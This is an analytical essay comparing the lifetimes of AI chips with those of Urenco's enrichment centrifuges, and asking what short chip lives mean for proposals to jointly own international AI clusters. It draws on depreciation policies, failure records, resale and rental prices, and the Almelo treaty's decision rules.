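# How Long Shared Facilities Last: AI Chips Compared with Enrichment Plants and Particle Colliders

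## Why the lifetime of a jointly owned facility matters

Companies train the most capable AI models on clusters, which are data centres full of AI chips wired to work together on one computation. An AI chip is a processor used to train or run AI models, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). A few very large companies own most of the computing behind the largest models of the day. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed an alternative in which several states, or states and firms, jointly own a cluster that none of them can use alone. The idea is often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together.

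Enrichment plants and particle colliders, the models for a jointly owned AI cluster, have equipment that runs for decades, whereas owners usually write off AI chips in three to six years. Partners in a plant that lasts thirty years can settle cost shares, votes and access once, but those in an AI cluster would have to raise money for new chips repeatedly, and they could reopen the terms at each purchase.

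### The case for joint ownership

Part of the case for joint ownership is cost. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments pooled their funds for CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion experiment ITER because the fixed costs were too high for universities and even some countries. They expect the same of frontier AI. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million at the time of writing and would cost $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run.

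The rest of the case is about power. A government or company that alone controls the most capable AI might use it against rivals or its own citizens. Belfield argues that partners make this harder. A joint project has to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing it will use, so nobody can easily begin one in secret. Members who dislike the direction can object and ultimately leave. A rival state also has less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the leader who planned one would have to involve allies and companies.

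Sastry and colleagues add that states could raise their contributions in steps, each matching the others. The more a state has put into the joint cluster, the less likely it is to be hiding another of similar size. They also say that a member worried about safety can hold back its next contribution, and that the project can halt before its next phase while the members address the worry.

None of this stops the state that hosts the chips from taking them. William MacAskill proposes two safeguards against this in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) He would give the leaders of every founding state a kill switch for the data centres. He would also encrypt the weights, the numbers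 that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

The advocates acknowledge several drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive or illegitimate government might capture the one organisation that controls AI. Forethought lists bureaucracy, bad decisions and leaks among the risks. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities, and puts the allied project first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but the low one for feasibility is hard to dispute.

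### The precedents

Advocates most often cite CERN, usually along with the space station and ITER. Belfield thinks all three are poor models for a frontier project because they do science with little military use and can safely include adversaries. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which allies pay and get access by tier, though he admits it is notorious for delays and overspending. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and MacAskill see a different problem with the CERN comparison: AGI is likely to serve mainly commercial purposes, not scientific ones. They therefore propose Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own communications satellites, as a further model. They offer it as a complement to CERN, without claiming it is clearly better.

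Sastry and colleagues compare a data centre to a uranium enrichment plant and a single chip to a single centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes. Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs need, and enrichment raises the proportion. Belfield likens a shared cluster that sends finished models to licensed users to a central plant that ships fuel to power stations. The two companies closest to this arrangement are Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, and Eurodif, a French-led venture in which Iran took a stake.

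### Who would pay for the next chips

The most sweeping proposal is also the vaguest on this point. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would ban training runs anywhere else above a set amount of computing. The paper suggests a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, on Belfield's figures. Member states would support the facility "collectively", but the paper does not specify cost shares, a body to approve the purchase of new chips, or a rule for resolving disagreements about a purchase.

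MAGIC's approach to developing models affects how soon it would need new chips. The facility would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to more capable ones only after showing that its work was safe. If it couldn't show this, it would pause. A monopolist that can wait has less need of the newest chips. If the ban held, the members could set the pace of replacement themselves, which no company in a race can do.

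Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and the leading AI and chip companies. Other customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partners would commit in advance to buying the next one. They would build a pilot cluster, train a model on it and, if satisfied, buy the generation after that for a larger cluster. They would sell or transfer the old chips to licensed companies and agencies in the member states.

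Belfield expects the decision to move to the next stage to arise every one to two years, which would mean fifteen to thirty purchases over three decades. He sees this frequency as an advantage because nobody has to make one huge commitment at the start and trust can grow over time.

Governments, companies and large investors would share the cost, though he gives no formula for dividing it. He considers making the decision itself by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by contribution. He finds that each option risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. So he expects the United States to decide after notifying or consulting the others, who would keep the right to complain and to leave. The clusters would be on American soil, so a departing ally would presumably leave its chips behind. Its leverage would come from being able to withhold its next payment,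 its engineers, or supplies from its chip industry.

Forethought's 2026 note includes a draft treaty, although MacAskill calls the note closer to work in progress than a finished publication and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. Under the draft, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would share 15%, and countries that keep to the rules would receive 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, with the proceeds meant to finance successive training runs. The draft requires members to contribute money or services but sets no schedule for contributions after those shares run out.

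Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which would be allocated in proportion to equity. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary but not the draft treaty, the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, releasing model weights and amending the treaty, but not buying hardware. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore approve or refuse new chips on its own. The other founders would have a different kind of leverage, because half of the computing capacity would be on their territory.

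A European proposal aims more to make Europe competitive in trustworthy AI than to restrain any one owner. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its proposed institution at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That figure comes from an earlier study, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which assigns it to competitive computing infrastructure. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and private partners, with extra income from licences and renting out computing capacity. Member countries would keep ultimate control. By the end of those three years, the first chips would have reached the lower end of the usual write-off range.

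### Four lifetimes and five other terms

The lifetime of a piece of equipment can mean four different things. Suppose a coach company buys a new vehicle for its express line between two cities. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | The coach |
|---|---|---|
| Physical life | The time until equipment fails or nobody can repair it any longer | 20 years, when the frame rusts through |
| Economic life | The time during which equipment earns or saves more than it costs to run | 14 years, when fuel, wages and repairs overtake the fares |
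| Book life | The period over which the owner's accounts spread the purchase cost | 8 years, with an eighth of the price charged to each |
| Frontier life | The time during which developers still use a chip design to train the largest AI models | 4 years, when a newer coach takes over the express line and this one moves to school runs |

These periods can change independently. The company's accountant could extend a coach's book life to twelve years without changing the coach itself, and a jump in fuel prices would shorten its economic life even if its condition stayed the same.

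A *replacement round* is a decision by the owners to buy the next generation of equipment. A *veto point* is a decision that needs a particular owner's consent. For example, a simple majority vote in which the United States holds 52% is a veto point for the United States alone. The *default outcome* is what happens to the facility if the owners fail to agree. The facility might keep running with its old equipment, close, or pass to one owner. The MAGIC paper, Belfield, and the Forethought draft treaty do not specify which of these would follow a failed replacement round.

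The *host* is the state or firm whose territory or premises the shared facility stands on. In Belfield's proposal, the host is the United States, while Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral place such as Singapore. A *hostage* is something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks an agreement, which makes its promise believable. A tenant's deposit is a mild example.

### Two arguments against sharing short-lived equipment

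The short life of AI chips gives rise to two objections to joint ownership. The veto argument is about bargaining among the owners:

1. AI chips have a short life at the frontier, so a cluster that is to stay there needs frequent replacement rounds.
2. Each replacement round needs the consent of every owner.
3. An owner whose consent the others need can withhold it until they make a concession.
4. Therefore each owner can repeatedly hold up the rest.

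Sastry and colleagues raise a similar worry about a scheme in which chips would start a large computation only after every party had signed it cryptographically. They write that such a scheme could concentrate "enormous power" in the hands of each party with a veto. They are discussing permission to run a computation, and the veto argument extends their worry to permission to buy the chips.

The hostage argument is about what keeps the owners loyal between purchases:

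1. A hostage makes a promise believable only while the party that gave it would lose something valuable by breaking the promise.
2. In a jointly owned cluster, the hostage is each owner's share of the chips.
3. AI chips lose value quickly.
4. Therefore the chips bind the owners weakly, and more weakly the longer ago the last purchase was.

Sastry and colleagues consider a similar case, a government reserve that would buy up new chips and control their release. The chips in the reserve would lose value as better hardware arrived, and the government might never recover what it had paid.

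A short frontier life is enough to start the veto argument, but the hostage argument requires the chips' earning power and resale value to fall quickly, which depends on their economic life. If a chip design dropped out of frontier training after two years and then covered its running costs for another eight, owners who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to buy new chips often. Their older chips would still have value as a hostage, though.

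## How long AI chips stay useful

Developers train their largest AI models on a chip design for about four years after its release, and the big technology companies spread the cost of the chips over five or six years. The chips can work for longer. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster entirely from second-hand parts, with 128 chips of a 2018 design, and ran AI models on it for a year. Economic life is the hardest of the four lifetimes to estimate because it depends on how scarce computing is, and computing was very scarce in 2026.

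### Book life

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that accountants charge to each year. If a company pays $60 billion for servers and gives them a book life of six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. With a book life of three years, it records $20 billion a year for three years and nothing afterwards. The total is the same, but the longer book life raises reported profits in the first three years.

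| Company | Book life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 years for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 4–5 years, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 years, 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | Up from 3 years in 2020 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | In use since 2023 |

The Amazon row comes from its 2025 annual report (Amazon 2026), and the Meta row from its 2024 results (Meta 2025). Mint's *The accounting uproar over how fast an AI chip depreciates* (2025) gives the six-year figures for Microsoft and Alphabet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, states its policy in its filings. Amazon's and Meta's policies cover servers and network equipment together, so neither company gives a book life for AI chips alone.

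Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long servers stay useful in the same month, in opposite directions. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a compilation of extracts from Amazon's filings, shows that the company raised the book life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Amazon credited better hardware, software and data centre design for the 2022 change. It then cut the estimate for some of the equipment back to five years, citing the faster pace of technology, especially in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025. The newsletter Deep Quarry reports that Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The early retirements are firmer evidence than the new estimate because that equipment actually left service.

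Meta's extension of its servers' estimated useful life cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Its finance chief presented the change as an efficiency gain. An accountant interviewed for BNN Bloomberg's *Meta's accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) said a company may have good reasons to make such a change, but noted that it also raises profit.

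Amazon and Meta may both be right about how long their own servers stay useful. Amazon rents most of its computing to customers, who can move to newer chips, while Meta mainly runs its own applications and can decide for itself when an old server is still good enough. But the useful life a company assigns to its servers in its accounts is a forecast, so it is weak evidence of how long the chips last.

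Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the crash of 2008, thinks these forecasts are badly wrong. In November 2025 he accused the largest cloud companies of overstating how long their equipment will stay useful in order to inflate their profits, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His main reason was that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, releases a new generation roughly every year, while the companies assume five or six years of use.

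The chip industry replied that old chips were still in use. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* collects the main replies. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100 chips ended, a customer took them immediately for 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100 chips sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. These are vendors' claims, and both companies need investors to believe that chips keep their value. Their examples also don't show how typical such cases are.

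Mint's columnist has less at stake and also thinks some of the critics exaggerate. Meta's extension saved it $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when its pre-tax profit was over $60 billion. The columnist suggests the method may matter more than the number of years. Companies charge the same amount each year, but chips may lose more value early on. Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, found that an H100 system in its third year of use sold for about 45% of the price of a new one. On a six-year schedule with equal yearly charges, a system halfway through its third year would still be valued at 58% of its original cost. A schedule of about four and a half years would match the resale price.

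The resale prices give Burry's side some support, but they fall well short of showing fraud. His argument from Nvidia's release schedule is weaker. A new chip makes an old one less attractive but doesn't stop the old one from earning money, and the 2026 rental market suggests that old chips were earning plenty.

### Physical life

The most quoted evidence that AI chips wear out quickly comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. That is nearly eight a day, but an interruption does not necessarily mean that a chip died.

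Meta counted an interruption each time the whole training job stopped. In a large training run, every chip works on part of the same calculation, and at each step the chips must exchange results before any can continue. A fault in one chip, cable or program therefore halts all 16,384 chips. Operators restart or replace the faulty machine, load the last saved copy of the model and resume training. Meta traced 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the memory attached to them. The others had causes such as software bugs, network faults and maintenance.

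A GPU fault doesn't always ruin the GPU, because some errors disappear after a restart. If all 220 of these faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, more than half of the original chips would still be working after six years. The true rate of loss was probably lower, although 54 days is too short to tell whether failures become more common as chips age.

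Supercomputers provide longer records. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. Memory errors were about three times as frequent on the newer H100s as on the A100s, but the H100s' other critical hardware did better. The study projected that a larger system would need about 5% spare capacity to cover failures. As in Meta's case, these are mostly errors, and the owner loses a chip only if it can't return to service.

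Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) describes three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. It also reports that a GPU's reliability depended heavily on how well the machine carried away its heat. Titan's GPUs were much older designs than today's AI chips, but its history shows that a large machine can last nearly seven years if somebody pays for major repairs.

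The cluster that Cao and colleagues built from used chips also shows that many chips sold in 2018 still work. They tested the chips under load before installing them, rejected those that failed, and kept about 10% more than they needed. The chips had survived both earlier use in a data centre and this test, so they aren't a fair sample of all the chips sold that year. According to the same paper, chips usually stay in a data centre for about three years, in line with the warranty, and owners retire working chips to make room for newer ones.

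In 2024 an unnamed Google architect, cited by Tom's Hardware, gave a more pessimistic estimate of one to three years for the service life of a data centre GPU. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) raises the possibility that extreme heat makes modern GPUs fail sooner, which is plausible given Titan's experience. But an anonymous estimate is weak evidence against machines that ran for six years or more, and most owners seem to replace chips that still work.

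### Economic life

Second-hand prices suggest that AI chips have a short economic life. Cao and colleagues collected prices from eBay listings for two Nvidia designs. The V100 came out in May 2018 at $10,000 and cost $60 in bulk by March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory came out in May 2020 at $12,000, and its price had fallen by 84.2%, to $1,900.

The researchers fitted both sets of prices with the same formula:

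P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, and τ is the number of months it takes the price to fall to 37% of P₀. The constant β sets the shape of the curve, and a value above 1 means that the price falls faster with age for much of the chip's life. The estimates are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100. On these curves, a V100 lost half its value in about three and a half years and an A100 in nearly five.

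I̶t̶

 is best not to lean on the early part of these curves. Bulk prices don't exist for chips that are still at work in the largest data centres, so the data start three to four years after launch. The curves imply a slow start and then a collapse, whereas Silicon Data's figure for the H100 implies a steep early fall. The A100's price is also less certain than it looks. A separate cost table in the same paper lists a used A100 at $5,800, three times as much, probably for the version with more memory.

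Rental prices, however, rose in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"), a Russian trade article, cites Silicon Data figures showing that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and between $2 and $3 later in the year. The price of renting the newer B200 rose from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80. A100 rental prices also rose.

Intrator told investors that CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100 chips that runs into 2029, and that prices for older chips were "at or above" their level of years ago. These are again a vendor's claims, and CoreWeave did not disclose the contract's price. The A100 design came out in 2020, but CoreWeave may have installed these chips well after that. The Tom's Hardware headline, which refers to profit nine years after deployment, may therefore overstate how long the chips will have been in use by 2029.

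A chip can lose 84% of its resale value while customers still sign up to rent it for years, partly because renters get more than buyers do. Someone who buys a used A100 on eBay still has to find a server, a network, cooling and electricity, all of which come with a rented one, already working. When powered buildings are scarce, much of the rent is a payment for the building. The difference between a chip's resale price and what it earns in place also affects whether it can serve as a hostage.

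Powered buildings were scarce at CoreWeave, which had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. Many existing buildings also can't take the newest equipment. Older halls can power and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack, enough for three servers with eight A100s each, which draw at most 6.5 kilowatts per server. Nvidia's current racks of 72 chips draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an owner can't install one in an older hall without rebuilding the power supply and the cooling. The choice is therefore often between running A100s and leaving the hall empty.

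Running costs give owners little reason to switch a chip off in such a market. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that deploying a modern 72-chip rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year, and the big cloud companies quote $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack. Even the lower rent could fall by 97% and still cover the running costs.

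The authors conclude that a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. Their rental figures are list prices, though, and large customers often negotiate lower ones. At the B200 rates Silicon Data reports, 72 chips would bring in around $3.5 million a year, and payback would take about 16 months. That's still much shorter than any of the book lives in the table. If rents hold up for even two years, the owner will have recovered the purchase price, and anything the chips earn later is extra.

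Old chips use far more electricity for the same work, which can outweigh their low purchase price. Per dollar of purchase price, the used V100s produced about 35 times as much text as a new B200 when running a small model, and about three times as much with a larger one. But once Cao and colleagues included the cost of electricity, the old chips made financial sense only where power was cheap. On an average electricity grid, running the larger model on V100s caused over 40 times the carbon emissions of running it on current chips.

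Scarce electricity can therefore shorten or lengthen a chip's economic life, depending on the building. In an old hall that can't house newer racks, newer chips can't use the power, so the A100s there could stay useful for years. In a hall that can house them, newer chips would do more with the same electricity, so the owner has a strong reason to replace the A100s.

The shortage could also end if chip makers and builders catch up with demand. Customers would then no longer need to settle for old chips, and rents for these would fall first. A slump in demand for AI would have the same effect more suddenly. Owners might also find it worthwhile to rebuild their old halls for liquid cooling, and newer chips could then replace the A100s there. A contract that runs into 2029 protects CoreWeave from falling rents only for the chips it covers, and only if the customer can keep paying.

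I would not, on this evidence, count on nine years.

A planner who assumed that AI chips stay useful for five or six years would be close to what most large owners assume, and would still have some protection if rents fell.

### Frontier life

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, has measured how long developers keep using a chip design to train frontier models. It counts a model as frontier if, when published, it was among the ten largest by the amount of computation used to train it. For each commercial chip design, it measures the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

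It is hard to know whether developers have used a chip design for their last frontier model on it, so Epoch leaves out any design used for one in the previous seven months. Epoch chose seven months because, among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same chip were no longer than that. If a design has gone longer without being used for a frontier model, developers probably won't use it for another.

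The five remaining designs from the V100 onwards had a median frontier life of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5). The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch gives more weight to the newer group because large industrial training runs began with the V100, and because each newer design was used to train about nine frontier models on average, compared with two for the older ones.

Five designs are a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. Developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lives slightly too long. Leaving out the designs still in use may make the median too short, since some of them could last longest. Developers also don't always say which chips they used. Epoch found nine frontier models, about a tenth of the total, whose unknown chips could affect the result.

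The 3.9 years begin when the chip design is released, so a consortium that received its chips a year later could expect just under three years of frontier use. A place among the ten largest models is also a fairly generous standard, and a consortium that wanted to train the very largest model would have to replace its chips sooner.

Even so, these figures suggest fewer replacements than the fifteen to thirty that Belfield's schedule implies over three decades. The partners would need about eight if they replaced the cluster only when developers stopped using each chip design at the frontier. Belfield's plan requires more because it follows the release of new chips, and developers keep using a design at the frontier after its successor arrives.

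### How a fixed cluster falls behind

A cluster can become less important even if every chip in it still works, because others keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total installed computing power will soon grow at about the same rate. With the total growing 2.5-fold per year, 60% of it would be less than a year old.

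Suppose a consortium builds a cluster with 10% of the world's AI computing and then buys nothing more.

| Years since purchase | World total (start = 1) | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.64% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 97.7 | 0.10% |

The cluster would lose 99% of its share before the end of a six-year book life. Slower growth in the world total would reduce the loss but not prevent it. After five years, the share would be 0.3% if the total doubled every year and 1.3% if it grew by 50% a year.

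Replacing each old chip with a new one wouldn't be enough to keep up. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a new chip would be about eleven times as fast as the old one after five years. If the consortium then swapped its chips one for one, its share would recover from 0.10% to about 1.2%. The rest of the growth in the world's computing power comes from buying more chips, so the consortium would have to buy more too.

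Staying at 10% would be expensive. The same study found that chip prices doubled about every five years, so the computing that a dollar buys grew by roughly 40% a year. With the world total growing 2.5-fold a year, the consortium's yearly spending on chips would have to rise by about three quarters every year, reaching about seventeen times its starting level after five years. This is a rough calculation from two trends that may not last, but it means that owners who want to keep their cluster's share must agree both to replace the chips and to spend more on them each time.

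A consortium may not need a constant share of the world's AI computing power if its members only want to train safe models for their own use, since an old cluster will do that as well as it ever did. But a shrinking share is a serious problem if they want to keep up with or stay ahead of outsiders. A worldwide limit on training runs elsewhere, as in the MAGIC proposal, would ease that problem for as long as the limit held.

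### The rest of the data centre

Chips and the servers around them account for most of the cost of a new AI data centre. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the server rack makes up about two thirds of a $4.5 million total, with land, buildings, electrical systems, cooling and other infrastructure making up the remaining $1.5 million.

Company accounts show similar proportions. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, and data centre land, buildings and related assets made up the rest, according to an extract from its filing on the data site edgar.tools. The same site's *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* lists $98.0 billion in servers and network assets and $55.6 billion in buildings. The buildings include Meta's offices, so this comparison is looser.

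The other parts last much longer than the chips. The best breakdown of lifetimes by part comes from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) spreads the emissions from making each part over that part's lifetime, which it bases on the operator's own practice.

| Part | Lifetime | Where the figure comes from |
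|---|---|---|
| GPUs and servers | 5–6 years of intensive use, then about 4 of lighter use | Jean Zay |
| Data storage | 9 years, with reconditioning | Jean Zay |
| Heavy equipment | 10–13 years | Amazon's accounts |
| Cooling | 20 years | Jean Zay |
| Power supply | 25 years | Jean Zay |
| Buildings | Up to 40 years | Amazon's accounts |

The study leaves out Jean Zay's building, which is more than 50 years old. Amazon's figures are the useful lives it assumes in its accounts, and its heavy equipment serves warehouses as well as data centres. The ten-year life given for Jean Zay's GPUs is long by commercial standards. A public laboratory can give its old chips to researchers with smaller jobs, while a company has to find paying customers for them.

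Because the chips need replacing much more often than everything else, their share of the total cost grows over time. If the owner of one of the $4.5 million racks replaced its $3 million of server equipment every five years at the same price, six sets of servers would cost $18 million over thirty years. Everything else would cost $1.5 million, or $3 million if the owner had to renew all of it once. The servers would then account for 86% to 92% of the total, up from two thirds at the start.

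The long-lived parts are therefore a modest share of the cost, but a new consortium would find them the hardest to get quickly. A site with a working power supply can house several generations of chips, provided that the chips suit the site. The cooling and power equipment in the halls built for 20-kilowatt racks may last another ten or fifteen years, but it can't support a rack that draws 120 kilowatts.

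## Urenco: centrifuges that outlived their expected life

When Urenco installed its first centrifuges in the 1970s, it expected them to last about ten years. The oldest at Capenhurst, in north-west England, ran for 34 years. Although the machines lasted, Urenco's owners have argued about who may buy the enriched uranium and which countries may have the technology, and in 2026 Britain asked for help in making fuel for its submarines.

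Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. According to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE together own the rest. The German government is a party to the treaty but holds no shares. Urenco has a plant in each founding country, at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau, and a fourth at Eunice in New Mexico. No single country hosts all the equipment, whereas the United States would under Belfield's proposal for AI.

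### How a cascade works

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most reactor fuel needs 3% to 5% uranium-235. Urenco heats a uranium compound until it turns into gas, then feeds the gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins very fast. The spin pushes the heavier isotope towards the wall, so the gas near the centre contains slightly more uranium-235. This gas then goes to another centrifuge, which enriches it a little further.

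If each step raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 30%, a figure chosen for illustration, seven steps would multiply the ratio by 1.3<sup>7</sup>, or about 6.3. That would take natural uranium from 0.7% uranium-235 to a little over 4%.

One centrifuge can process very little gas, so each step uses many of them side by side, and a plant needs thousands. Because of this, operators can leave a failed machine in place while the rest of the cascade keeps running. In Meta's training run, by contrast, one faulty chip stopped all the others.

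A centrifuge can spin for decades because hardly anything touches its rotor. The rotor turns in a vacuum, so there is almost no drag. It stands on a small bearing, and magnets hold its upper end without contact. Operators also keep it at the same speed for years, which avoids the strong vibrations that occur when a long rotor speeds up or slows down.

### Thirty-four years instead of ten

Mike Peers, the chief nuclear officer at Capenhurst, gave the ten-year figure in an interview with the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He said the oldest machines on the site ran from 1982 to 2016. If they had lasted only the expected ten years, Urenco would have installed their third set of replacements in 2012.

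These were the site's oldest machines, so their 34 years may well be longer than average. Urenco had also been enriching uranium for nearly a decade by 1982, and its centrifuges from the 1970s may have had shorter lives. Urenco's *The Netherlands* dates the start of operations at Almelo to 1973 and lists two plants still running there, SP4 and SP5. The numbering implies three earlier plants, which have evidently closed.

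SP5, which provides more than 90% of Almelo's capacity, is a better guide to modern machines. It opened on 15 May 2000, and its thousands of centrifuges were still spinning 25 years later, according to Urenco's *25th anniversary for enrichment plant SP5* (2025). But many of the machines are much younger than the plant, because Urenco added its seven halls gradually until 2012.

Peers says that centrifuges, like many kinds of machinery, fail more often when they are new or old and very rarely in between. The newer models fail so rarely that he doesn't think they are near the end of their lives. He has an interest in praising his own plant, but he is describing how machines have already performed, while vendors' claims about AI chips are mostly about future years.

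Urenco leaves failed centrifuges in place until there are enough of them to justify a refurbishment, then replaces them with new ones. The buildings and supporting systems last longer than the centrifuges. The Capenhurst plant that opened in 1982 has outlasted its oldest centrifuges, and Urenco brought it back into service after finishing a major upgrade in 2024.

Slow technical progress probably did as much as sturdy construction to keep the old centrifuges in use. Peers puts the improvement in centrifuges over more than fifty years at roughly tenfold, which is a doubling about every fifteen years. A thirty-year-old centrifuge therefore competes with machines about four times as good. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips, a thirty-year-old chip would compete with chips about two million times as fast, if that trend could last so long.

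In 1970, the founders didn't know they were buying an asset that would last for decades, because nobody had operated a commercial centrifuge plant for long enough to find out. In *The Urenco enrichment plants*, Chamberlain (1977) told a conference in Montreal that each of the three countries had spent more than ten years developing its own centrifuge and had only reached the stage of building a pilot plant when they combined their projects.

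If the governments shared the engineers' expectation, they agreed to own the centrifuges jointly while assuming they would have to replace them within about ten years. If so, Urenco is a better precedent for AI chips than its long record suggests, because the prospect of early replacement did not deter the founders. But it is a poor guide to how they would have coped with replacing everything each decade, because the centrifuges lasted longer than expected.

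The treaty also allowed any of the three governments to leave on one year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, which meant from July 1981. None has left. The ten-year minimum may have nothing to do with how long anyone expected a centrifuge to last.

### What Urenco's accounts assume

Urenco's accounts put centrifuges and computers side by side.

| Asset | Book life |
|---|---|
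| Plant and machinery | 2–60 years |
| Buildings | 12–40 years |
| Motor vehicles | 4 years |
| Computer equipment | 3–5 years |

The first row covers far more than centrifuges, and Urenco doesn't publish a separate figure for them. The computers are presumably ordinary business equipment, and the company writes them off slightly faster than the largest technology companies write off their servers.

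On 1 January 2024, Urenco added five years to the book life of only some types of centrifuge. Like Meta's extension for its servers, the change raises reported profit, but Urenco had stronger grounds than Meta because it relied on operating data and had already seen machines last more than three times as long as expected.

Disposing of a centrifuge is harder than disposing of an old AI chip, which its owner can sell on eBay. Urenco has to dismantle the centrifuge, decontaminate it and keep its design secret. The money the company sets aside for decommissioning rose by €44 million in 2025, partly because it had brought more centrifuges and containers into use. Its engineers are working on ways to reuse the centrifuges' outer casings.

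### What the governments decide together

The Treaty of Almelo, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. Each representative has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto, but only over matters that come before the committee.

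| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Exporting equipment or enriched uranium beyond the three countries | All three governments |
| Sharing or licensing the technology elsewhere | All three governments |
| Choosing the site of a major new plant | All three governments |
| Changing the ownership of the company | All three governments |
| Settling questions about safeguards and secrecy | All three governments |
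| Amending or ending the treaty | All three governments |
| Enlarging a plant on an existing site | Urenco's board |
| Refurbishing old cascades | Urenco's board |
| Signing contracts with customers | Urenco's board |

The last three rows describe how the company works in practice. Urenco's annual report states that the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. In 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that Urenco's board, not the shareholder, is responsible for running the company, including signing contracts. It added that the state, as a shareholder, does not see those contracts.

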